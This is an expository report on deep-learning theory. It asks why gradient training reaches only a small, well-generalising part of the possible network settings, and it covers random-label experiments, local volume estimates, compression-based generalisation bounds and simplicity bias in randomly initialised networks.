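# How much of the space of possible neural networks training reaches, and why

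## What is being compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs a prediction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and one more number, called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The most common rule, ReLU (rectified linear unit), changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between units. Training changes the weights and biases but not the architecture. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

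Training uses a set of examples with known answers, called the training set, and a score called the loss, which falls as the network's predictions get closer to those answers. Gradient descent repeatedly makes the small change to all the weights that would lower the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. Each run starts from randomly drawn weights, called the random initialisation. Two runs on the same data therefore start with different weights, and they usually see the examples in a different order. A number called the random seed fixes all these random choices. Researchers usually measure generalisation by the trained network's accuracy on a test set, which contains examples not used in training.

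Large networks often interpolate, meaning they make no errors on their training set. They also tend to have many more weights than training examples, so an enormous number of weight settings interpolate, and many of those would do badly on the test set. Yet gradient training keeps ending at settings that do well. How small a part of the possibilities training reaches, and why it stays there, depends a good deal on what one counts.

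### Weight settings and functions

"The space of possible networks" can mean two things. Parameter space, or weight space, contains every setting of the weights for one architecture, so a network with a million weights is a single point in a million-dimensional space. Function space contains the functions those networks compute, where a function is defined by its outputs on every input under consideration. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map, which links the two spaces. If Θ is the set of allowed weight settings and F is the set of functions the architecture can express, the map sends each θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that a network with those weights computes. SGD searches Θ by changing the weights, but how well the network generalises depends only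 on which function in F it ends up computing.

The blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, which summarises work by one of the main researchers in this area, gives the example of a network that classifies images of two by two pixels, each black or white. There are 2^4 = 16 possible images. If the network answers only yes or no, a function is a list of sixteen answers, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 such lists. Every setting of the weights computes one of these functions, so weight space can be divided into at most 65,536 sets, one for each function.

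Some functions may be impossible for a given architecture to compute. A reader's comment under the same post shows this with a still smaller case, a single unit with two binary inputs, two weights and a bias. There are four input patterns and therefore 16 possible functions. Each pattern defines a plane that divides the three-dimensional weight space, with weights that answer "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Together, the four planes divide the space into 14 regions. None of these regions computes "exactly one input is on" or its opposite, so no training method could find those two functions with this architecture. The regions also differ in size. Weights drawn uniformly from a cube around the origin compute "both inputs are on" one time in 48 and "always yes" 13 times in 48.

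A somewhat larger network can produce every possible set of outputs on the sixteen tiny images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each, so 36 weights are enough for the sixteen images. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, and give each input its own hidden unit (a unit between input and output) that switches on just before that spot. They then move along the line and set the output weights one by one. Each new weight corrects the output for its own input without changing the earlier outputs.

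Now suppose the training set consists of ten of the sixteen images. The other six answers are free, so 2^6 = 64 functions fit the training set perfectly, and only one of them is right about all six remaining images. The number is far larger with real data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways to label the test images, but in 90 percent of runs SGD found one of the same few tens of them. Two networks count as the same function here if they agree on the 100 test images, whatever they do on other images. This way of counting is coarse, but without it the same function would hardly ever appear twice.

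### Many settings, one function

Many weight settings give exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space, but the next layer still receives the same sum. A layer of 40 units can be ordered in 40!, or about 8 × 10^47, ways.

ReLU also allows the weights to change continuously without changing the network's outputs. If all the weights going into a hidden unit, including its bias, are multiplied by a positive number α, the unit's output is multiplied by α too, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) credits Dinh and colleagues (2017) with the observation that this rescaling can make the loss around a network look arbitrarily flat or sharp. Any measurement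 made in weight space therefore needs to be checked for sensitivity to rescaling.

Since α can take any positive value, a function fills whole curves and surfaces in weight space, and counting its settings one by one makes no sense. Researchers measure volume or probability instead. They fix a distribution over weights, usually the one that supplies the random initialisation, and ask how often a draw from it computes the function f. The answer is the prior over functions:

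P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here M is the parameter-function map, p(θ) is the chosen distribution, and the bracket equals 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise.

The claim that training reaches few functions is therefore separate from the claim that it reaches little of weight space. Suppose one of the 64 functions that fit the ten tiny images takes up nine tenths of the volume of all the weight settings that fit. A training method that always ended at that function would reach only one function in 64, but the weight settings it found would not be unusual. Much of the disagreement over why networks generalise is about whether real networks are like this.

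### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the question its present form with an experiment in the same 2016 paper as the theorem above. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. This left no relation between image and label to learn. They did not change the architectures or the SGD settings. One would expect training to stall, or at least to slow badly.

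It did neither. The table gives results for four architectures, all without explicit regularisation (added measures, such as a penalty on large weights, that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely).

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
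| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The small networks memorised the random labels almost or entirely without error, but on new images they did no better than guessing, which scores 10 percent with ten classes. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The same networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

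A variant of the experiment shows that these architectures have settings that fit true labels but generalise badly, which fitting false labels alone does not show. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a share of the labels, and the networks again fitted everything. If we treat the images that kept their true labels as the training set and the corrupted ones as the test set, the finished network is perfect on the training set and, scored against the true labels, close to guessing on the test set. SGD can therefore reach such settings when some of the labels are corrupted, but it reaches different ones when it trains on true labels alone.

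This was awkward for classical learning theory, which guarantees good generalisation when the class of available functions is too limited to fit noise. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss the natural reply that perhaps the architecture can express nearly anything (its nominal capacity), but gradient descent reaches only a limited part of that range (its effective capacity), and the classical theory applies to that part. The random labels count against this reply too, because SGD fitted them. Newer explanations mostly appeal to a preference for simple functions among those that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual network to generalisation, as the classical theory did for the simplicity of a whole class. They regard the puzzle as still open.

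### Three senses of "reached"

The claim that SGD can fit random labels is compatible with the claim that training reaches only a small group of networks, because the two use "reach" differently. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) write A for a learning algorithm, meaning the architecture and the whole training recipe, including the step size and the number of passes over the data. A(D) is then the set of networks that A can end at on the data set D, which can have more than one member because training involves chance.

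In its narrowest and ordinary sense, "the reached set" is A(D), the networks that training reaches when the data and the recipe stay fixed and only the random seed varies. This set is small. It is also the one that matters in practice, because people who train a network have one data set and want to know what they will get.

One can instead keep the data set but allow any optimiser and any starting point. Every parameter setting with minimal training loss then counts as reached, however badly the network generalises, because the gradient is zero at such a point, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. The only remaining question is which settings fit the data. A claim that training "cannot" reach some network is interesting only if it limits where training may start and how long it may run.

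In the widest sense, the recipe is fixed and the data can vary without limit. Arpit and colleagues define the effective capacity of A as the set of all networks that lie in A(D) for at least one D. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) has a related definition that limits computation. It defines capacity as the largest number of examples for which gradient descent can memorise every possible labelling within a budget t. The random-label experiment is about capacity in this wide sense. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 10^50,000 possible labellings. SGD fitted labellings drawn at random, so it can presumably fit the great majority of them, and the set of networks it reaches is enormous.

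The tiny images show how much the answers can differ. When the 36-weight network is trained on ten images from random seeds, it might reach a handful of the 64 functions that fit them. If one can choose the starting point freely, it can reach all 64. If one can also choose the data, and train on all sixteen images with any labels, it can perhaps reach all 65,536 functions. Arpit and colleagues compared real data with noise and concluded that a measure of capacity that leaves out the data set is unlikely to explain generalisation, which is a good reason to use the narrow sense by default.

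### Four explanations

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, separate two questions that people often confuse: why large networks generalise at all, and how to make a network that already generalises do better. The following explanations address the first question, so they concern why all four architectures in the table above score far above 10 percent. The gap between 51 and 86 percent falls under the second question.

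This report compares four explanations of why training reaches some networks rather than others. The first is that the architecture's parameter-function map gives simple functions far more of weight space than complicated ones, so most settings that fit real data also generalise. The second is that training settles where degeneracy is greatest, meaning where the weights can change most while the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. The third is that gradient descent favours some of the networks that fit the data over others because of where it starts and how it moves. The fourth is that real data have so much structure that they confine training to a few directions, whatever the architecture and optimiser.

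These explanations can all be partly true. Their predictions differ most clearly for guess and check, an impractical procedure that draws random weights repeatedly until a setting fits the training set. A network found this way should generalise about as well as a trained one if the architecture explains why trained networks generalise, and clearly worse if gradient descent does.

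## How small the reached set is

Researchers have quantified the size of the reached set in several ways, and the results differ by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude because the methods measure different things. Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, is a convenient example for comparing the results. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text.

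### Counting runs

If each of N weights takes up b bits of memory, a network has at most 2^(bN) settings. For 31 million weights of 32 bits, that is 2^992,000,000, a number with almost 300 million digits.

Suppose the data set and the recipe stay fixed and only the random seed varies. If the computation is deterministic, each seed produces one network. A 64-bit seed has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so training reaches at most one setting in 2^991,999,936.

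This fraction is tiny, but the calculation doesn't depend on how training works. A program that only drew random weights from the seed would also reach at most 2^64 settings, and so would guess and check. It is more useful to know how the runs spread over functions, since all 2^64 seeds might give different functions, or nearly all might give one of a few. The odd-or-even digit experiment by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggests that runs concentrate heavily on some functions, though only for a small task and a coarse way of telling functions apart.

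The limit of 2^64 also disappears if the data set can vary, because each data set has its own 2^64 possible networks. The weights of the example network hold 992 million bits, or 124 megabytes, and any larger corpus of text holds more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report in *How much do language models memorize?* that a modern model with 8 billion weights takes up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much. There are then far more possible corpora than weight settings, so counting cannot rule out that every setting can be reached by training on some corpus. Counting does show that a great many corpora must lead to the same setting, since there are too few settings for each corpus to have its own.

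### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use an algorithm to estimate how likely randomly drawn initial weights are to land near a particular trained network. They call this probability the local volume.

1. They take the trained network as the anchor and compute its predicted probabilities on a fixed sample of inputs. For Pythia 31M, the sample was 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in total.
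2. They choose a random direction in weight space and move away from the anchor in a straight line. As the weights change, so do the predictions, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved from the anchor's. A binary search finds the distance at which the average divergence reaches 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At that distance, the altered network gives tokens drawn from the anchor's own predictions about 1 percent less probability than the anchor does, on a geometric average.
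3. They repeat this for many directions, 1,000 in the case of Pythia. The distances, or radii, outline a region around the anchor. With n weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average of the radius raised to the power n.
4. They convert volume into probability by weighting each point along a line by its density under the Gaussian distribution that supplies the initial weights. Without this step the answer is often infinite. If a pixel is blank in every image of the sample, for example, the weights attached to it can grow without limit and the predictions stay the same.
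5. They choose flat directions, in which the predictions change slowly, more often than steep ones, and divide by a factor that corrects for the uneven choice. This step is called preconditioning. To find the flat directions in a large network, they use running averages of squared gradients, which the popular optimiser Adam already keeps.

For Pythia 31M, the estimate was about 1 in 10^(360 million). Taking the base-2 logarithm and dividing by the number of weights gives nearly 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits used to store each one.

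A probability this low cannot come from counting stored settings. If all 2^992,000,000 settings were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^-992,000,000 (32 bits per weight), and a neighbourhood of many settings would have a higher probability.

Part of the excess arises because the estimate tends to be too low. Suppose the region around the anchor is an ellipsoid with 31 million axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the radius in that direction to about 1.4. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. Almost every sampled radius is therefore too small by a factor of about 7, and raising that factor to the power of 31 million makes the volume too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude. More samples hardly help, because directions close to the long axes are so rare. Preconditioning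 reduces the error by an unknown amount. The probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit on the region's probability. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close it comes to the true value.

The Gaussian weighting probably adds to the excess. The initial weights cluster around zero, so the density is much lower for weights that training has made large. A weight five standard deviations from zero has a density e^12.5 times lower than a weight at zero, a difference of 18 bits for that weight alone.

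The figure also depends on the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume for Pythia shrinks roughly as the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would remove another 31 million orders of magnitude. (The learning coefficient, central to the second explanation, is the corresponding exponent for the loss.) Reordering the units within a layer gives the same function elsewhere in weight space, but counting these copies would change the figure much less. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1,166 orderings, so even a hundred such layers would change the exponent of 360 million by less than 120,000.

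More important for the question of why training ends where it does, local volume is not the probability that training reaches a network. Scherlis and Belrose write that probability, for a region A of weight space, as a product of two factors. One is μ₀(A), the probability that the initial weights already fall in A. The other is the average factor by which training raises the density of networks in A. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data, this gives

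log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + log [d(A) / d(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in the region and d is the average rise in density. The algorithm estimates μ₀ only. If μ₀ differs far more between regions than d does, volume decides where training ends up, and the volume hypothesis is right in this form.

### Poisoned networks

One test of that idea is whether networks that fit the training data but generalise badly have smaller volumes. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks, so Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding generalization through visualizations*, made them on purpose by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images. These networks still had a low training loss but generalised worse. Huang and colleagues then used random directions in much the same way to measure the basin around each network,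 meaning the nearby weights whose loss stays below a cutoff. In the small networks they tested, the poisoned networks had smaller basins.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network, using a version with 3.4 million weights. They replaced the loss cutoff with their KL cutoff and measured behaviour on 1,024 held-out images outside the poison set. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume, with and without preconditioning. Its volume was also smaller when they used clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

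Local volume tended to fall during training. For Pythia it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, which fits the idea that a network becomes harder to specify as it learns. The poisoned ConvNeXt network had a larger volume than the normal one for much of its training, apparently because the poison term was slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the validation and poison images diverged sharply.

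This is decent evidence that badly generalising networks occupy smaller regions, but weaker evidence that this is why training rarely reaches them. The two networks were trained on different losses, so the experiment did not test whether SGD is more likely to reach a large region than a small one under the same loss. It also relied on an estimator whose error depends on a region's shape, and poisoned regions may be more elongated as well as smaller. Scherlis and Belrose claim only that the results are broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis.

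### Description length

The negative logarithm of local volume is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a network up to differences that hardly matter. One can also compress the network directly and count the bits. A fixed decoding program can produce fewer than 2^(k+1) networks from descriptions of k bits or fewer, because there are only 2^(k+1) − 1 such strings. If the 31-million-weight network still works after its weights are rounded to 4 bits each, the rounded network is one of at most about 2^124,000,000, out of 2^992,000,000 possible weight settings.

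Unlike a count of seeds, a short description also guarantees something about generalisation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies the principle to AI agents that do machine-learning research, puts the reason simply: with a finite set of descriptions fixed in advance, only that many hypotheses can ever arise. Take a single network chosen before anyone has seen the data. The probability that its error on m independent examples understates its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). For 2^k candidate networks, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most 2^k times as large. Setting that product equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

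true error − training error ≤ √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

Small Inception, one of the networks in the random-label experiment, takes up about 52.8 million bits at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the formula limits the gap to 19. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. If the network could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the gap would be at most 0.26. No such compression exists for a network that has memorised random labels, because one could recover the labels from it, and 50,000 random choices among ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits. At that length the formula gives 1.07, which is consistent with the total failure of these networks on new images.

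The guarantee holds because there are few short descriptions. It holds for any code fixed beforehand, even one that gives the shortest descriptions to complicated networks, so it does not provide the theorem about individual networks that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing. It also does not explain why training ends at compressible networks.

Language models are hard to compress enough without ruining them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds better than guessing for such models, the largest of which had more than 800 million weights. These bounds treat each document as one example, and there are relatively few documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) say in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that these bounds require such severe compression that the models write ungrammatical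 text.

Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead. Tokens in a text are not independent, so they replaced the inequality above with one for martingales, which only requires comparing each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. With 1.2 trillion tokens of evaluation data, they could use publicly available LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to about 2 bits.

| Model | Upper bound on loss (bits per token) | Upper bound on share of wrong next-token guesses |
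|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These guarantees apply to models that people use, but they cover only new continuations of contexts that occur in the data, not new contexts. They also weaken as models get larger, even though larger models perform better, because the bound adds a penalty for every weight.

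Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved on this with a bound that takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. They applied it to Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. In a worked example with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap between training loss and expected loss comes to at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss in this example is around 2 nats and guessing would give about 11, so the bound is meaningful but loose. It tightened as the models grew. (The largest model, with 12 billion weights, failed to round properly, and they left it out.)

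Rounding still counts a fixed number of bits for each weight, even if the weight holds nothing learned in training. Finzi and colleagues therefore also used prequential coding, which counts bits according to what the network learns. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks, which take almost no information to specify because only the architecture and a seed are needed. The sender compresses the next piece of data with the current network and transmits it. Both then train their networks on that piece, and they repeat these steps until all the data has been sent. The receiver then has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number the trained network would need to encode the same data, estimates the information in the network.

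For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If that trend holds, larger networks need fewer bits per weight. At the sizes tested, the estimate was looser than the one from counting rounded weights, but extrapolation suggests it would become tighter at 20 to 30 billion weights. Finzi and colleagues concede that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve and do not explain why the curve has that shape.

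*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortened the codes much further. A prequential code has to reproduce the exact training text, including its unpredictable parts. In requential coding, a "student" network proposes its own training samples from a shared random seed, and a "teacher" trained on real data picks which ones to use. The code records only the picks, which take few bits when student and teacher already agree. This gives about 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal language models. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones. The code describes the student, which closely follows the teacher but isn't identical to it. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the code's length without producing the code, because encoding can be prohibitively slow. All these lengths are upper limits, because a better method may find a shorter description.

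Compression is hard to separate from generalisation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the extra length of the prequential code on average bounds from above a form of the trained network's description length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), this extra length tracked the generalisation error with correlations above 0.9. Such a high correlation is not very surprising, because the code consists of the network's losses on labels it has not yet trained on, so a recipe that generalises well early in training gets a short code. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning applies to networks that fit their data this closely.

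### Storage capacity over all data sets

All the description lengths above are for networks trained on real data. To see how many networks one recipe can reach when the data vary freely, one can measure how much a network can memorise. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so any information the model holds about it must be memorised. They measured this information as 704 minus the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the model, and summed it over the data set.

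As the data sets grew, the total amount of information the networks memorized rose and then levelled off. The plateau was close to proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average over architectures with 80,000 to 7 million weights was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the memory therefore raised the capacity by only 9 percent, and the share of the stored bits that the networks used fell from about 22 percent to 12 percent.

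Morris and colleagues point out that this is a lower limit on capacity, because gradient descent may miss settings that would store more. It is also a lower limit on the reached set in its widest sense. If one can recover C bits about a random data set from the trained network, training must be able to end at roughly 2^C different networks or more, since a smaller set could not carry that much information. For 31 million weights at 3.51 bits, that is about 2^109,000,000, compared with 2^64 for one data set. This is still a tiny fraction of the possible settings, but training may be able to reach the rest too, since many of them compute the same functions and others may store the same information less efficiently.

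Capacity evidently depends on the architecture, the training recipe and what there is to memorise, so the figure of 3.6 bits per weight is not universal either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels on its own family of networks and found about 0.78.

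Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with a modern corpus. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000 of its 7 terabytes of text. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of particular passages rises with the amount of data until the capacity is full, then falls as the models pick up reusable patterns instead. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some random and some generated by short formulas, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences far sooner than the others. These results suggest that networks need much less of their capacity to learn structured data than to learn pure noise, which is presumably why the codes of Qiu and colleagues can be so short.

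### Bits needed to single out good networks

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, turned the question around and asked how rare good models are in a wider space of candidates. They choose a distribution over models and a target error ε, and define the inductive bias required as

I = −log₂ Pr[test error ≤ ε]

for a model drawn from that distribution. If one model in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits.

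The study compared two kinds of candidates. The first are smooth random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions, and constrained to fit the training data. The second are plain ReLU networks with nine layers of 512 units, trained from different random seeds.

| Task | Random smooth functions (bits) | Trained networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
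| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Recognising a character from one example (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

On digits, using neural networks instead of smooth functions saves about 2,530 bits. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that using neural networks at all contributes much more than choosing a particular architecture. Omniglot is the exception. Its task is to match a new image to one of five examples, and plain networks save relatively few bits because nothing in them reflects that structure.

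The direction of this comparison is more reliable than its size. Boopathy and colleagues trained only 100 networks per task, so they could directly observe events with a probability down to about 1 in 100, or 7 bits. For rarer events, they fitted a curve to the 100 test errors and estimated the probability from its tail. The 327 bits for CIFAR-10, a probability of about 1 in 10^98, come from this curve, whose mathematical justification covers models that are linear in their parameters, not deep networks. The estimate also depends heavily on the target error. At the error rate of DenseNet, a strong convolutional architecture, the same method gives 7.2 bits for CIFAR-10 instead of 327.

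The networks in the second column had already been trained by gradient descent, so their figures show how much test error varies within the reached set of one recipe. They do not measure how rare good networks are among all the weight settings that fit the data, so they cannot separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

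## The first view: architecture favours simple functions

Researchers can isolate the architecture's contribution by skipping training. They draw the weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat. Those who have done this, mainly Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and Ard Louis at Oxford and Damien Teney at the Idiap Research Institute, find that random networks of the usual kinds compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. On their view, most of the concentration on simple functions exists before training starts. They argue that gradient descent efficiently finds weights that fit the data, but that other methods would mostly end at similar functions, because simple functions take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the data.

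Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that SGD may improve generalisation somewhat, but they conclude that it is not the fundamental reason networks generalise. They cite studies in which plain gradient descent came within a few percent of SGD, and others in which networks trained without any gradients still generalised well.

### The Boolean experiment

The main experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 input patterns, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights 10^10 times from one distribution and 10^7 times from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

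If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice in 10^10 draws would be less than 1 in 10^18. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. Ranked from the most to the least common, their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which gives the function of rank r the probability

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N), with N = 2^128

Since ln N is about 89, the most common function should appear about once in 89 draws and the thousandth most common about once in 89,000. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the choice of weight distribution changed the curve very little. If the law holds down to the last rank, P(f) varies over about 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment covered only about eight of these directly, because 10^10 draws cannot reveal probabilities much below 10^-10, and the rest is extrapolation.

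All the high-probability functions were also simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits. A program then read through the string and added each new pattern to a dictionary, as in file compression, and a smaller dictionary meant lower complexity. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights gave a similar result on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. More probable labellings tended to have fewer images near a boundary between classes.

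### Where the bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

The idea behind the bound is that common functions have short descriptions. Suppose a short program can run through the possible weight settings and work out the probability P(f) of each function f. It can then use a standard code to give f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more common functions get shorter code words. The code word and the program, which takes a fixed number of bits c, together describe f completely. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, so K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f))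 + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). No program can compute K(f) for every function, so the bound uses an approximation, and the constant a adjusts for its different scale.

The argument has two gaps. First, it puts an upper limit on P(f) but doesn't show that P(f) is uneven. The bound would hold even if each of the 2^128 functions had probability 2^-128, because none of them takes much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound describes the bias in a biased map but doesn't prove that a map is biased. Second, the constant c is a problem in small systems, since a program that simulates a neural network probably takes more than 128 bits by itself. The evidence for the bound at this scale is therefore empirical. The bound has worked well for several unrelated maps, including the one from RNA sequences to their folded shapes and one from financial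 mathematics.

### A theorem for a single unit

The bias towards simple functions has been proved for very simple networks. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a perceptron with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and no bias term. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of input patterns, out of 2^n, for which the output is 1. They proved that when the weights are random, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^-n. The theorem covers any weight distribution that stays the same when the sign of a weight is flipped, including the usual Gaussian centred on zero.

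The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. All 2^n combinations of signs are equally likely, and the main step shows that, whatever the sizes, each combination gives a different t. With two inputs and weights of different sizes, there are four cases. If both weights are positive, every pattern except "both inputs off" gets a "yes", so t = 3. If only the weight of larger size is positive, t = 2. If only the other is positive, t = 1, and if both are negative, t = 0.

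An even spread over t is far from an even spread over functions. If coin flips decided the answers, t would almost always be close to half the patterns. With seven inputs, coin flips would produce the function "always no" about once in 2^128 draws, whereas a random perceptron computes it once in 128. Seven perceptron functions output "yes" for exactly one pattern, and together they have a probability of 1/128, so each has an average probability of 1/896. Many more functions share the 1/128 for t = 64, so each of those is much less likely on average.

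Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy, where a function has low entropy if nearly all its answers are the same. Such functions are simple, because a short formula can list the few exceptions. But some simple functions have high entropy, such as the one that copies the first input, which gives "yes" for exactly half the patterns. The theorem therefore covers only one kind of simplicity. In simulations, functions with the same t also differed in probability, and the simpler ones were sometimes more common.

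For deeper networks, Mingard and colleagues proved that each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy, whatever the inputs, provided that the layers are infinitely wide. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) gives an extreme example of the effect of depth. In a ReLU network without bias terms, there is some chance that every unit in a layer outputs zero, which makes all later layers output zero too. With enough layers, the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every input. With 40 units per layer, this would take about a trillion layers, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

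### How strong the preference has to be

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complicated one, a random network can be likely to compute a complicated function, because there are far more complicated functions. The blog post *a brief note on simplicity bias* raises this objection using strings of bits. Only 129 strings of 128 bits contain at most one 1, while about 2.4 × 10^37 contain exactly 64. So even if a string's probability falls quickly as its entropy rises, most of the total probability may still be on high-entropy strings.

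Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, worked out how strong the preference has to be. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the two exponentials cancel and all levels of complexity are equally likely. If α is instead 0.8 and K runs from 0 to 128, any one function at the lowest level is about 7 × 10^30 times as likely as any one at the highest. But the highest level contains so many more functions that a random network is still about 50 million times as likely to compute a function from that level as from the lowest.

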